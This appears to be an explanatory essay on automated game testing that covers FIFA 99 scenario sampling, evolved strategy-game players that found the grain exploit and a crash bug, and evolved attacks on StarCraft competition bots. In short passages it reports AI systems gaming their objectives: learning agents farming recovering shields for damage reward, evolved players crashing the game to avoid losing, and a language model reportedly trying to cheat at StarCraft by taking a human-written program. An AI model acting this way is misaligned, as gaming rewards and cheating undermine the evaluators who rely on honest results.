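In the other main scenario, the program removes every player except a shooter and a goalkeeper. Southey and colleagues describe it with six numbers, two each for the shooter's position, the goalkeeper's position and the point at which the shooter aims. If each number can take ten values, this scenario has a million combinations, compared with 100 for a corner kick. Xiao's version lets the game choose the best shot, which leaves four numbers. He expresses them as the distance between the two players, the angle between them and the shooter's angles to the two posts.

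A flat picture can't show four or six numbers at once, so SoccerViz shades the shooter positions that a rule covers. When the designer clicks on one, it draws the matching goalkeeper positions. One rule in the papers covers a triangle of the pitch from which the shooter will probably fail. A designer who thought those shots should go in more often would call the triangle a hard spot.

Many of the rules described reasonable football. One predicted a high chance of scoring from a sharp angle, which is normally difficult, but Xiao thought it was fair because the goalkeeper was out of position. He also tried a version with ten numbers, adding the speeds of the ball and both players. One rule from that version sensibly predicted a goal from a chip (a shot lifted over the goalkeeper) as long as the ball was not rolling away from the shooter too fast.

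A third scenario in the thesis produced a more suspicious rule. It predicted a good scoring chance when the attacker started to one side of the goal, dribbled across the front of it, then turned sharply towards it. The rule was about 97 per cent accurate on 30 samples. In the replays, the goalkeeper sometimes came out to challenge the attacker, then ran back when he got too far from the goal. If the attacker turned at that moment, he had a clear chance.

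This scenario already had seven numbers, so Xiao kept the search smaller by not having the attacker shoot. Instead, the program used the rules from the shooter-against-goalkeeper scenario to judge whether the attacker had reached a good position. Any errors in those rules carried over into the new ones, and Xiao suspected that this was one reason why the rules for this scenario were poor overall.

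### Which samples to take next

Sampling near the boundaries is only one way to choose new situations. Xiao compared six methods:

- **Random sampling** ignores the rules.
- **Uncertainty sampling** picks situations where the predicted chance of scoring is closest to 50 per cent.
- **Bagging and boosting** are two ways of training a "committee" of ten slightly different models. The program then samples where the models disagree most.
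- **BootstrapLV** also uses a committee, but picks situations by a lottery in which greater disagreement gives a better chance of selection.
- **Rule-based sampling**, the team's own method, tries the boundaries of the rules, areas with few samples, the surroundings of results that contradict a rule, and areas that no specific rule covers.

He measured how much of the true scoring area each method found and how often it marked a non-scoring point as scoring (a false alarm). He also ran the methods on artificial maps, where he knew the right answer because he had drawn the regions himself.

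| Test | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial map | 2 | At 1,500 samples, random sampling found more than every method except rule-based sampling. At 2,500 it had the most false alarms. |
| Artificial map | 10 | At 200 samples, every method except BootstrapLV found more than random sampling. |
| Corner kick | 2 | At 1,500 samples, random sampling and BootstrapLV found the most. Random sampling had the most false alarms and rule-based sampling the fewest. |
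| Shooter against goalkeeper | 4 | At 1,500 samples, bagging, boosting and rule-based sampling found more than random sampling. |
| Dribbling attack | 7 | No method did better than random sampling. |

Random sampling does well in two dimensions because it covers the pitch densely. Three hundred samples are equivalent to a grid with about 17 points along each side. In ten dimensions, the same 300 samples are equivalent to a grid with fewer than two points along each side, so their placement matters much more.

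Uncertainty sampling did badly on both two-number tests. If shots from some area go in half the time, it keeps returning there, even though more samples won't make the outcome any more predictable. BootstrapLV's lottery can favor less informative situations when there are many of them. If 4 situations in a pool of 100 are very informative and the other 96 are each a tenth as informative, the lottery is 2.4 times as likely to pick one of the 96 as one of the 4 (9.6 against 4).

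Xiao concludes that rule-based sampling is the best choice when samples are limited, but the evidence is fairly weak. He averaged only five runs of each experiment and accepted differences at the 10 per cent significance level, so with this many comparisons some of the differences are probably due to chance. His method also had to stop early on the two-number artificial map because it couldn't handle the growing number of rules. For something as simple as a corner kick, a studio would lose little by sampling at random.

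### The perfect pixel

Southey and colleagues sample coarsely because players can't reliably hit one perfect pixel. The program only has to find regions large enough for players to hit repeatedly.

Xiao built this idea into his evaluation. For the corner kick, he divided the target area into a grid of 200 by 200 cells, filled small holes in the scoring regions, joined regions that were close together and deleted any with fewer than 30 cells. He calls this blurring. Measured against the blurred map, the rules covered around 40 per cent more of the scoring area and produced around 40 per cent fewer false alarms. The rules themselves were no better, but they scored higher because the test no longer penalised them for missing small patches.

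A simple model shows when the argument works. Suppose that a kick into a round patch of radius r always leads to a goal and that a kick anywhere else never does. The player aims at the centre, and the kicks scatter around it in a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each direction. The chance of hitting the patch is

1 − e^(−r²/2σ²).

The distances here are invented:

| Player's typical error (σ) | Patch of radius 10 cm | Patch of radius 2 m |
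|---|---|---|
| 1 m (casual player) | 0.5% | 86% |
| 25 cm (after months of practice) | 8% | almost 100% |
| 0 (script) | 100% | 100% |

Practice helps a lot with the small patch, but 8 per cent is still much worse than the 40 per cent that almost anyone can get from the Alberta region. A player would have to cut the aiming error to about 10 centimetres for the small patch to be as good. So the argument still holds fairly well when players practise, at least while larger sweet spots exist. But nobody in either FIFA 99 project measured how accurately experienced players could aim.

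It fails against scripts, which can repeat an input exactly. Game companies now spend considerable effort countering players who use software or special hardware to get around human limits. *Battlefield 6 Anticheat Push Gets EA Cheat Content Removed From Cronus Zen* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Electronic Arts complained to the maker of two controller devices, the Cronus Zen and the Strike Pack, and got cheat content for its games removed from them. *PUBG Broadens Console Anti-Cheat to Target Lag Switches and Single-Fire Tools* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the makers of the shooter PUBG have begun to act against tools that fire at a physically impossible rate.

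Sports games have the same problem. *No Crying Foul* (Lilly, 2026) describes a wave of permanent bans for cheating in the basketball game NBA 2K27 in September 2026 as part of a wider war against cheaters and automated play. By November, the bans extended to AI-assisted cheats that use computer vision, according to *NBA 2K27 Begins Banning Players for AI-Assisted Vision Cheats* (Kicevski, 2026).

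These reports show that some players will use a machine's precision when it gives them an advantage, although none of the reports is about a perfect pixel. This may not matter much in a game against the computer, where people who run a script spoil only their own fun. In online competition, a studio has to catch the scripts or remove the weakness, and a deliberately coarse map won't help it find the weakness. The Calgary search might, because it presses every button with perfect timing and so can find sequences that are too difficult for a person but easy for a script.

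### What the designer decides

SAGA-ML requires only a quantity to measure, such as the probability of scoring. It reports every region it finds, without testing whether the behaviour there is unwanted. A designer then decides which regions are faults, which is why the team call the analysis "semi-automated".

Xiao explains why they could not automate this part. An ordinary software test compares a program's output with its specification, but there is no specification for how a game should feel. When many parts of a game run together, even its developers aren't sure exactly what behaviour to expect. Southey and colleagues add that if designers could express their goals formally, software could check them. For example, a designer might want players to win a fight with no more than 40 per cent of their health left. But designers are usually balancing many loosely defined goals at once.

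A designer can use the rules to check a belief about the game, such as "no shooter can score from more than 6 metres away". Southey and Holte expected designers to spend much of their time looking for peculiar rules and replaying the samples behind them. After changing the game, the designer would run the analysis again and look at the new rules. Having a specific behaviour to watch makes the designer's judgement easier, but an odd rule can still go unnoticed in a long list.

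The team presented the system at Electronic Arts studios in Vancouver and Orlando. The Vancouver studio then adapted the abstraction layer to FIFA 2004 and began using SAGA-ML and SoccerViz in developing the FIFA series. Southey and colleagues suggest running small analyses a few times a day, large ones overnight or at weekends, and a fixed set of samples regularly to check that changes haven't broken anything.

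The team regard the studio's decision as substantial validation. It is good evidence that professional developers found the tools worth trying on a real product, but the team don't name any weakness the studio fixed because of the tools or say how much testing time they saved. Xiao acknowledges that the system requires extra design and programming, and that someone has to adjust its many thresholds by hand for each new scenario.

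Frostbite, the Electronic Arts group behind the company's game engine, says the learning goalkeepers in FC 26 trained in hundreds of thousands of in-game situations. Nobody wrote the rules these goalkeepers follow, so a programmer can't look them up. Black-box sampling would still work, since it depends only on what the goalkeeper does.

### A map or a sequence?

A sequence gives a developer a specific attack to watch and shows that it is possible. It can also reveal a manoeuvre that nobody had thought of, such as the penalties that the Calgary program won by switching control away from the attacker. But a developer who has only the sequence can't tell whether a repair has removed the weakness or just shifted it.

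To answer that question, the developer can make a new map after the change and see whether the scoring region has disappeared, shrunk or moved. SoccerViz can also send any sample back to the game for replay, so the developer can still watch individual examples.

However, a map covers only the scenario that someone has set up. The Alberta corner kick ends with a shot at the first touch, so its map could not include the shortest Calgary attack, in which the attacker controls the ball, steps away from the goalkeeper and then shoots. A studio could combine the two methods by first evolving a sequence that scores and then mapping which changes in its aim and timing still produce a goal.

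## Rise of Atlantis: evolved players find loopholes in a strategy game

Both research teams working on FIFA 99 had their programs measure goals, which makes sense in football. But a strategy game lasts for hundreds of turns. A loophole could involve farming, trade, recruitment or a combination of them, so a tester would already need to know roughly what the loophole was to describe it in advance.

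In 2008, Salge and colleagues evolved computer players whose only goal was to win Rise of Atlantis, then examined how the successful ones won. They did not describe in advance what a loophole would look like.

Rise of Atlantis, a game from the Technical University of Braunschweig, is set in a pre-industrial world with some fantasy elements. Its map is divided into tiles. Every turn, a player gives an order to each unit, which is either a single hero or a troop of ordinary people. Units can harvest, build, trade and fight, and villages provide recruits, taxes and a market. The developers deliberately made the game too complex for anyone to calculate the best strategy.

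Salge and colleagues bred players only to win because a search for winning play should move towards a dominant strategy if the game has one. The search should also drop any action that never helps, which they call an inferior choice. A designer can then check what the successful players have in common and what none of them ever do. The team was looking for flaws that would spoil the game, and did not expect this method to show whether the game was fun.

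### Deleting the losers

The Calgary search ranked its football attacks with a formula based on distance from the goal. Nobody has a formula for how good a strategy is in Rise of Atlantis, so the team used coevolution, in which candidates play against each other:

1. Create 128 players with random genes.
2. Pick two at random, have them play a match and delete the loser. Repeat until 32 players are left.
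3. Pick two survivors at random, cross them and mutate about one gene in the result. Repeat until there are 128 players again.
4. Go back to step 2.

The team stopped the evolutionary run after about 24 hours. Each match eliminated one player, so a generation took 96 matches. The players needed no graphics, which made the matches faster. The server sent them only the information a human player would have had. After twenty generations, they played significantly better than the initial random players.

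A single match is a rough way to judge a player. With n players left, each has a 2/n chance of being picked for the next match. If a player always has the same chance p of winning, its chance of surviving the cut from 128 to 32 is about

(32/128)^(2(1 − p)).

This gives 25 per cent for a player that wins half its matches, 33 per cent for one that wins 60 per cent and 76 per cent for one that wins 90 per cent. Good players often disappear through bad luck. Better strategies still spread over many generations, but a single player's survival is weak evidence that its strategy is good.

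*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a stricter test, the dominance tournament, which Stanley and Miikkulainen had already devised in 2002. The best player of a generation counts as dominant only if it beats every earlier dominant player, and each comparison takes 288 games. A player with a 60 per cent chance of winning each game would lose a single game two times in five, but a 288-game comparison less than once in a thousand. Salge and colleagues report neither such a test nor win rates for the strategies they call dominant.

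### Three kinds of computer player

The genes set the parameters of a decision-making scheme that people had written. They could not list a response to every situation, because the map alone has trillions of variations. A player built this way could mostly reflect its programmers' own taste in strategy. To reduce this risk, the team used three very different schemes. Six or seven undergraduates spent three months building each one.

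In the Swarm design, each unit decides for itself, with no overall plan. It has simple motivations, such as hunger, loneliness, curiosity, fear and anger, and each makes some actions more likely. The genes set the strength of each motivation. Useful group behaviour still appeared. Units that disliked being alone moved in clusters, which worked well both in war and in managing resources.

The Councillor design has separate councillors for war, infrastructure, expansion and resources. Each has a list of requests, such as a new workshop or more soldiers, and the genes help determine which councillor's requests come first. This player can save up for an expensive building, and people find its decisions easy to follow. However, it responded poorly to attacks and sudden changes.

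The Reactive design checks for known situations, such as enemies on the border or a resource shortage, and uses the genes to choose and rank responses. It handled attacks much better than the Councillor but depended on a lot of hand-written code.

To the team's surprise, the Swarm players were the most effective at finding both strategies and bugs. Salge and colleagues attribute this to speed, since a simple player decides quickly and so gets through more generations in the same time. The rules also changed often during development, and the students could easily adapt the simple player, while the groups with more complex players struggled to keep up.

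The Councillor may also have been unable to find some loopholes because its programmers had fixed many crucial decisions in the code, where evolution could not change them. The three designs did not play an equal number of matches, so the study can't separate the effect of speed from that of how much evolution could change, or from the skill of the three different groups of students. The results still give a studio with limited computing time a good reason to try a crude, fast player before building a clever one.

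### When grain pays for more workers

The introduction described a loophole in which players sold grain to hire more and more troops. The game's rules show why falling prices did not stop them.

Each person eats one unit of food per turn, and each member of a troop also costs one gold piece per turn. Suppose that a worker brings in g units of grain per turn, after allowing for the time spent carrying it to a village. One unit goes on food, which leaves g − 1 to sell. At a price of p gold pieces per unit, the worker's profit per turn is

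p(g − 1) − 1.

At the normal price of two gold pieces, this profit is positive if g is more than 1.5. As the player sells more grain, the price should fall to 1/(g − 1), where the profit is zero and there is no reason to hire more workers. But prices in the game never fall below one gold piece, and at that price the profit is g − 2. Any worker who harvests more than two units per turn therefore stays profitable, however much unwanted grain the villagers already have.

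The paper does not give the size of a harvest, so this table assumes four units per worker:

| Price of grain | Profit per worker per turn |
|---|---|
| 2 gold (normal price) | 5 |
| 1 gold (lowest price allowed) | 2 |
| ½ gold (without the minimum) | ½ |
| ¼ gold (without the minimum) | −¼ |

If hiring a worker costs 20 gold pieces (also an invented number), ten workers whose harvest sells at the minimum price earn enough each turn to hire one more. The workforce then grows by 10 per cent per turn, from 10 to about 1,170 after 50 turns. The player would eventually run out of fields or recruits, though not buyers. Units also harvest better with practice, which makes the strategy stronger.

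The calculation also shows why lowering the minimum price could be enough to remove the strategy. A player could still make money from some grain, but each new worker would help push the price down, so the growth would stop.

Salge and colleagues think an experienced human player could have found this strategy too. To use it, that player would have had to repeat the same boring orders for an exponentially growing number of troops.

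### Iron, horses and a ten-hour game

The evolved players also showed which parts of the game were not worth using. When the designers made iron more expensive and harder to produce, most players stopped making anything that required it. In one version, players had to build a stable before training horses, and they gave up horses as well.

A computer player may ignore a feature because the feature is useless or because the programmers gave the player no good way to use it. The team could rule out the simplest version of the second explanation for iron, since the same kinds of player had made iron goods before the costs went up, and players had also trained horses until then. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a count of unused features would have been.

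Exploration, by contrast, seemed well balanced. Most players settled on a moderate amount. Too little limited their options, while too much meant losing units far from the main force and meeting the enemy early. A designer would probably want a decision like this, where neither extreme is best.

The team also considered the game too long. Matches lasted 300 turns on average, so a person who spent two minutes on each turn would need ten hours to finish. The team noticed that the early buildings and tools in particular took too long to produce. People may play faster or slower than the evolved players, but even a game half as long would take an entire afternoon.

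### A troop of minus one people

Several players evolved ways to crash the game. The procedure unintentionally rewarded this, because the loser of a match was usually deleted and a crash could prevent a loss. A program that learned to score points in the arcade game Q*bert later exposed a bug in a similar way.

The most memorable crash in Rise of Atlantis began when a player starved a hero almost to death, which lowered the hero's general efficiency. The number of people he could hire depended on that efficiency and could now be zero. When he hired a troop in this condition, the game created one with nobody in it and crashed.

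The game removed a troop when deaths reduced its size to zero. This troop started at zero, so the first death reduced it to minus one and the game never removed it. The "zombie" troop produced food and gold every turn and crashed the game when it got into a battle. The food and gold presumably came from the rule that charges food and pay per person. A troop of minus one people would eat minus one unit of food and receive minus one gold piece, so its owner would gain one of each.

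A human tester would be unlikely to find this bug, because people tend to feed their heroes and don't usually send a dying one to recruit an army. Unlike with the grain strategy, there was no need to discuss whether the designers might want to keep it.

### One surprise removed, another kept

In a later round of evolution, many players hired more troops at the start than they could afford to keep. The extra troops gathered resources and provided protection for a while, and these benefits outweighed the trouble that followed.

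The designers had not foreseen over-hiring or the grain strategy. Both involved hiring large numbers of people, and both helped a player to win. Yet the team removed the grain strategy because it would make the game less fun, and kept over-hiring because it looked enjoyable and gave players more to do in the opening. They also noted that players could win without over-hiring, so it left other choices open.

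A program that reported every unforeseen strategy would have reported both, though only the grain strategy was an exploit. The team's original plans covered neither, so they had to look at each strategy and imagine playing it to decide whether it was an exploit. The case doesn't show what they would have done with a strategy that was fun but also necessary to win.

Two of the researchers later tried to automate part of this judgement. Salge and Mahlmann, in *Relevant Information as a Formalised Approach to Evaluate Game Mechanics*, acknowledge that the 2008 method still needs a person to decide how much fun a strategy would be. They propose measuring how much a player has to know about the state of the game in order to play well. For a given strategy, this is

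I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A|S),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the player's next action and H(A|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. If two equally likely situations require different actions, the player needs one bit of information. If the same action is best in both, the player needs none. A strategy that wins a lot with zero bits is therefore probably dominant.

They tested this on a small battle game in which each side had three groups of creatures. In one version, players could win more than 60 per cent of their games without using any information. One good strategy was to always attack the first group, since the game redirected the attack if that group was already dead. The researchers then made attacks on dead groups useless and changed the rules for striking back. The best players now won more than 70 per cent of their games, but they had to look at the state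 of the battle.

This is a neat test, but it might not have caught the grain strategy. A grain farmer has to know where the fields and the nearest village are, so the measure would be above zero even though the play is dull. Salge and Mahlmann also leave open whether a dominant strategy is undesirable in a particular game.

### A better game, without figures

Salge and colleagues say that human play tests before and after the changes show that the game became more fun. They publish no ratings and don't say how many people took part or what the team asked them. This is too little evidence to support the claim, especially as the people who made the changes also ran the tests.

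The comparison with human testers is also weak. None of the winning strategies had been obvious in earlier play tests, but the team calls those tests superficial, and more thorough testers might have found the grain strategy in a week.

The findings themselves are more certain, because anyone with the rules can check that the minimum price keeps grain profitable, and a programmer can reproduce the troop of minus one. How well the method would work on other games is uncertain, since the evidence comes from one student-built game that programs could play quickly without graphics. The team found that adding evolution took little extra work because the game needed computer opponents anyway, but they had designed those opponents to evolve from the start.

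### Evolved players in other games

Leigh, Schonfeld and Louis, a team in Nevada, had much the same idea at the same time. In *Using Coevolution to Understand and Validate Game Balance in Continuous Games*, they tested CaST, their own game, in which two ships compete for points. A player can carry crates to base, claim territory by moving over it, or steal the opponent's crates. The team wanted each strategy to beat one of the others and lose to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

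The team evolved two populations against each other. They also tested each candidate against successful opponents from earlier generations, so that it could not succeed just by beating the current ones. When they increased the reward for territory, both populations unexpectedly switched almost entirely to stealing. A thief would follow its opponent and wait for a crate to steal. If the opponent was claiming territory instead, the thief followed behind and claimed each tile back. The team redesigned stealing and adjusted the points until the evolved players used a wide mix of strategies.

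CaST gave clearer results than Rise of Atlantis because its designers had named the three strategies in advance and could see how much time each player spent on them. But this also meant that evolution could only mix those three. Leigh and colleagues warn that a search may miss a dominant strategy that its players cannot represent, and they leave whatever the search misses to human testers.

In the card game Hearthstone, a player chooses a deck of 30 cards before the match. In *Automated Playtesting in Collectible Card Games using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), García-Sánchez, Tonda and colleagues evolved decks and had a fixed program play each one 16 times against each of eight decks made by people. The evolved decks won more often than the human ones had, and three of the nine best contained Dr. Boom, a card that players had long considered too strong.

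But four of the nine contained Fel Reaver, a powerful creature whose owner loses three cards from the deck whenever the opponent plays a card. A human opponent would respond by playing as many cards as possible, but the computer opponent didn't change how it played. A simple count would therefore have made Fel Reaver look more suspicious than Dr. Boom. One of the researchers, an experienced player, recognised the false alarm, and the team confirmed it by watching the games.

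Rise of Atlantis could have had the same problem, since a strategy may beat every evolved player and still lose to a person. *RuleSmith* (2026), which uses language models to play a small strategy game and then tunes the game's rules, also finds that balance depends on which players take part.

Some recent work no longer requires anyone to read the strategies. *A Multi-objective Coevolutionary Approach to Game Balance using Hypervolume Movement Metrics* (Raj, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) evolves attackers and defenders against each other and calculates how much each side loses compared with a game in which the other side cooperates. The game counts as balanced if the losses are about equal. *Where Does Balance Break?* (Mukai, Kato and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer choose an acceptable range of win rates, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and searches for the settings at which a character's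 win rate leaves that range.

Such numbers help a studio that has to check new values every two weeks, but they are less useful for finding a grain strategy. If both sides in Rise of Atlantis farm grain equally well, each wins about half the time, so the game passes a win-rate test even though neither side has a real choice to make.

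## StarCraft: evolving attacks on competition programs

The grain strategy in Rise of Atlantis came from a rule about prices, so it could have worked against any opponent. Other sweet spots exist only because of how the opponent plays. If a computer-controlled army always marches in a long thin line, a player can beat it repeatedly, even though the rules treat both sides equally.

In 2011, Blackadar and Denzinger looked for such weaknesses in StarCraft, a science-fiction war game in which both players give orders at the same time instead of taking turns. They tested programs from the first StarCraft AI competition, which the Expressive Intelligence Studio (EIS) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran in 2010. According to EIS's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), 28 teams took part.

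In a full game of StarCraft, players gather resources, build bases and produce armies. The first two of the four tournaments left all of that out and consisted of battles between ready-made armies. Blackadar and Denzinger chose three of these battles:

- **Scenario 1:** a small group of zealots, who fight hand to hand, on each side of a flat map.
- **Scenario 2:** two kinds of flying unit on the same map. Mutalisks shoot, and one shot can hit several enemies that are close together. Scourges blow themselves up when they touch an enemy.
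- **Scenario 3:** a large group of marines, who shoot, and medics, who heal them. This map is bigger and has ramps and high ground.

Seven programs entered the first tournament. Two of them, FreScBot and Sherbrooke, also entered the second. FreScBot won both.

### An order for every unit

A football attack needs only one action sequence, because a player controls one footballer at a time, but an army needs a sequence for every unit. Kidney and Denzinger, in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (multi-agent systems), had already evolved attacks of this form against rescue robots students had programmed for a simulated earthquake. One evolved team helped the students' robots save as many people as possible. Another got in their way, which showed where the robots failed to cooperate.

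Such a search is much harder in StarCraft. Each unit has six basic actions. It can move north, east, south or west, or attack the closest or the weakest enemy in range. The search program gives each unit one action per second for up to five minutes, or up to 300 actions. A full five-minute attack by nine zealots therefore takes 2,700 actions, and the number of possible attacks, 6²⁷⁰⁰, has more than 2,100 digits. The number of possible twenty-step attacks in FIFA 99 had 22 digits.

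The units also have to act together. If nine zealots each pick an action at random, the chance that they all move in the same direction is

4/6⁹ ≈ 1 in 2.5 million.

The zealots would have to make matching choices for many seconds in a row to fight as a group. If only one happens to do the right thing, it will probably fight alone and die.

Blackadar and Denzinger dealt with this by using macro actions. A macro action is a ready-made manoeuvre that takes up a single entry in a unit's list. Some of their macros control one unit: it walks up to the closest or weakest enemy and attacks, or, if it is a medic, finds the weakest friend and heals it. Others coordinate several units:

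- **Gather** moves all the units towards the centre of their group.
- **Team attack** brings a group within range of the weakest enemy and attacks it.
- **Team heal** sends injured units and a medic towards each other, away from the enemy.
- **Stim** makes marines with enemies nearby use a drug that speeds them up but costs them health.

When a unit reaches a team macro in its list, the macro starts immediately and overrides whatever the other units involved were about to do. In Scenario 1, a zealot has ten options: the six basic actions, two individual attack macros, gather and team attack. If all ten are equally likely, the chance that at least one of nine zealots calls a team attack in a given second is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent.

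With ten options instead of six, there are even more possible attacks. But a far larger share of them involve sensible teamwork, so the search is much more likely to find a good one.

A macro also adapts to the battle. Unlike "move north", "attack the weakest enemy" leads to different movements in different situations, and if the target dies, the team switches to another. An evolved attack therefore has some of the flexibility of a reinforcement learning policy, although the order of its macros is fixed. But people have to write the macros, so the search is unlikely to find a weakness that requires a complicated manoeuvre nobody thought to include.

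Atalla and Denzinger introduced coordination macros in 2009 to test computer players for ORTS, a free strategy-game engine with its own annual competition. The categories in ORTS (2008) included a battle with 50 tanks and another with 20 siege tanks and 50 marines on each side. Atalla and Denzinger tested programs for one competition scenario and found weaknesses much faster with macros than without. They also found weaknesses that the earlier method had missed within the same resource limit.

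### Scoring a battle

Blackadar and Denzinger ran their search for ten generations of 20 candidates. A quarter of the new candidates came from mutation and the rest from crossover. As in FIFA 99, four out of five changes targeted the actions just before things went wrong. One computer ran the game and the search program, and another ran the competition program. A complete search could take up to 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours), but seldom took that long.

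The fitness function measures how far ahead the evolved army is after each step. It adds the difference between the armies in surviving units to the difference in health. It weights each surviving unit by its build cost, so a mutalisk (250) counts five times as much as a marine (50), and weights each unit's health by the amount it starts with.

Suppose that nine zealots fight nine others, and after a while eight are left on the evolved side and six on the other. A zealot has a survival weight of 100, so the first difference is 100 × (8 − 6) = 200. Its health weight is 160. If the eight have 60 per cent of their health left on average and the six have 50 per cent, and health counts as a share of the full amount, the second difference is

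160 × (8 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.5) = 288.

The total for this moment is 488. If it falls sharply at the next step, the targeted operators know where to make a change.

Blackadar and Denzinger's score counts the health the enemy has left rather than the damage the attackers have done, which matters because programs can exploit a reward for damage. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team rewarded learning programs for damage in StarCraft II, where some enemies have shields that recover over time. The programs learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again. With a score based on remaining health, a recovering enemy would reduce the attackers' lead.

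### Why a win was not enough

At first, the researchers counted any loss by the competition program as unwanted behaviour. But in some scenarios, they watched the program lose and still could not tell what it had done wrong. They therefore added a survivor margin, which required the search to win with at least a certain number of its units alive.

A textbook model of combat, Lanchester's square law, helps to explain why a narrow win reveals so little. (Blackadar and Denzinger don't use it.) If every unit can shoot at every enemy and all units are equally good, an army of a units that defeats an army of b units will have

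√(a² − b²)

survivors. The formula also works backwards. For an army that starts with 28 units, this table shows how small an equally skilful enemy army would have to be to leave the same number of survivors:

| Survivors out of 28 | Equivalent enemy army |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.98 |
| 10 | 26.2 |
| 20 | 19.6 |
| 24 | 14.4 |

A win with one survivor is like starting with a tiny fraction of a unit more than the enemy. One lucky shot could explain it, and a person watching the battle would see nothing unusual. A win with 24 survivors is like facing an army half the size, so the losing program must have wasted a lot of its strength somehow.

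Each StarCraft candidate played only one game, since 200 candidates at five minutes each account for the full 1,000 minutes. Blackadar and Denzinger don't report replaying the winning attacks to see how often they worked, whereas Chan and colleagues ran each football attack ten times and the best ones another 100 times. The large margin makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the same orders would win again.

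### Beating the champion

The researchers tried three versions of their search on every program that ran properly, in ten combinations of program and scenario. The version with only basic actions won none. The version that also had macros for single units won one, against FreScBot in Scenario 2. The version with team macros added won all ten, each by a large enough margin for the researchers to study the opponent's weakness.

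The first two scenarios had no marines or medics, so stim and team heal could not have helped. The improvement in them must have come from gather, team attack or both. The paper gives only one result for each combination, but a difference between one win and ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

The most one-sided victory was over FreScBot in Scenario 3, where the evolved army won with 24 of its 28 units left. The evolved army kept using the gather macro, so it moved slowly but stayed together. FreScBot's units advanced in a long line and never stopped to regroup, so its marines arrived a few at a time and its medics were too spread out to heal them properly. The marines also never used stim. The armies met at the top of a ramp near the evolved army's side, where marines shooting up from below are more likely to miss.

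The square law shows how much damage the long line could have done by itself. If two equal armies of 28 meet all at once, they destroy each other. If one of them instead arrives as four separate groups of seven, the other has

√(28² − 4 × 7²) ≈ 24

units left at the end. The close match with the real result is a coincidence, since the model leaves out the ramp, the drug and the medics, and the four groups are invented. But it does show that arriving in pieces can turn an even battle into a rout.

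None of the macros refers to high ground. The evolved army fought at the top of the ramp because its repeated gathering had kept it from advancing farther. A person could exploit the same weakness by keeping the army together on high ground and waiting, which doesn't require pressing buttons at inhuman speed.

FreScBot lost even sooner in Scenario 2, where one of the first 20 candidates beat it before any evolution had taken place. FreScBot packed its flying units tightly together, so exploding scourges did heavy damage. The search program's units had spread out only because their random moves took them in different directions. The researchers needed only random orders and some macros to win, so the win is little help in judging the value of the genetic algorithm.

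Human players also normally kept mutalisks close together, to stop opponents from picking out the weak ones. EIS reports that a team from Berkeley found a different fault with this habit during the same competition: mutalisks stacked on top of each other do not all fire.

Other programs lost for different reasons. UTPABroncScript waited in a corner and sent two zealots to explore. When the evolved army attacked those two, the rest did nothing to help. ItClusters pulled injured units out of the fight to protect them, which Blackadar and Denzinger call a good idea in itself, but this left too few units fighting.

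In Scenario 2, the search beat ItClusters with nine of its twelve mutalisks left, but the researchers found ItClusters' weakness difficult to describe. Their best explanation was that the search's units had been about twice as spread out.

Beating a champion may also be less impressive than it sounds, because only two programs entered the second tournament and FreScBot had needed to beat only Sherbrooke. Blackadar and Denzinger point out that the programmers had no entries from earlier years to practise against. Such practice still seems to matter. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave language models an hour each to write a StarCraft program. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against the seven strongest opponents.

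### Programs that crashed

Three of the seven programs crashed in at least one scenario. Sherbrooke crashed in all three scenarios, within the first five games and before either side had given an order. Windbot crashed in Scenario 2 whenever it lost its last unit. Its programmers may have assumed that the game would end at once, but it took one more frame (a twenty-fourth of a second). MSAILBOAT crashed in Scenario 1 the first time the evolved army was down to a single unit, and in Scenario 2 a few seconds after the enemy came into view.

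Blackadar and Denzinger count these crashes as successes, because they could reproduce them at will and testing is meant to find faults. This is reasonable, but the genetic algorithm contributed little to finding them, since all three versions of the search caused the crashes, including the one with only basic actions. Playing several games in a row was enough to crash Sherbrooke, and the researchers suspect that it failed to clear its memory between games.

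That fault may never have mattered in the competition. According to Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, the organiser started every game by hand on two laptops. Sherbrooke came second in both tournaments.

### The opponent or the rules

Salge and colleagues changed the game when they found the grain strategy, but nobody would change StarCraft just because FreScBot marches in a line. FreScBot's programmers need to fix the bot instead. A player who learns to beat FreScBot may not have learned anything that works against other opponents.

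The board game Go provides an extreme example. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes attack programs that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97 per cent of their games. Amateur players easily beat the same attack programs, which win only by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. Their success therefore reveals a fault in KataGo rather than in the rules of Go.

StarCraft itself had faults that a program could exploit. Churchill explains that the competition software did not limit how many actions a program could send to the game. By sending enough, a program could slide buildings across the map or walk soldiers over walls, which the game's developers had never intended. The organisers banned anything that StarCraft players already considered cheating, so they could rely on the players' own definition of unfair play.

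Enforcing the ban was harder. In 2010, a person watched all of the games, of which there were about 60. The next year there were 2,340, so the organisers required every team to submit its source code, partly to make cheating easier to detect. Entrants can also cheat outside the game. Lane (2026) reports in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by taking a program that a person had written.

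Blackadar and Denzinger's search gave each unit only one action per second and won through ordinary movement and fighting. Its wins are therefore much easier to attribute to weaknesses in the opponent.

### When losing is a fault

A competition program is supposed to win, and its programmers would want to know about any way of beating it, so a loss is a good test for unwanted behaviour. In FIFA 99, a goal was only a rough test, because players are supposed to score.

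The same test would be useless for most games that people play for fun. Players wouldn't enjoy fighting an opponent that never lost, and many of an opponent's weaknesses are there for them to discover. Blackadar and Denzinger say that human testers must decide which weaknesses to fix in such a game. A studio might like an opponent that rescues injured soldiers, as ItClusters does, even though this makes it easier to beat. It would probably be less happy with an army that stands in a corner while two of its members die.

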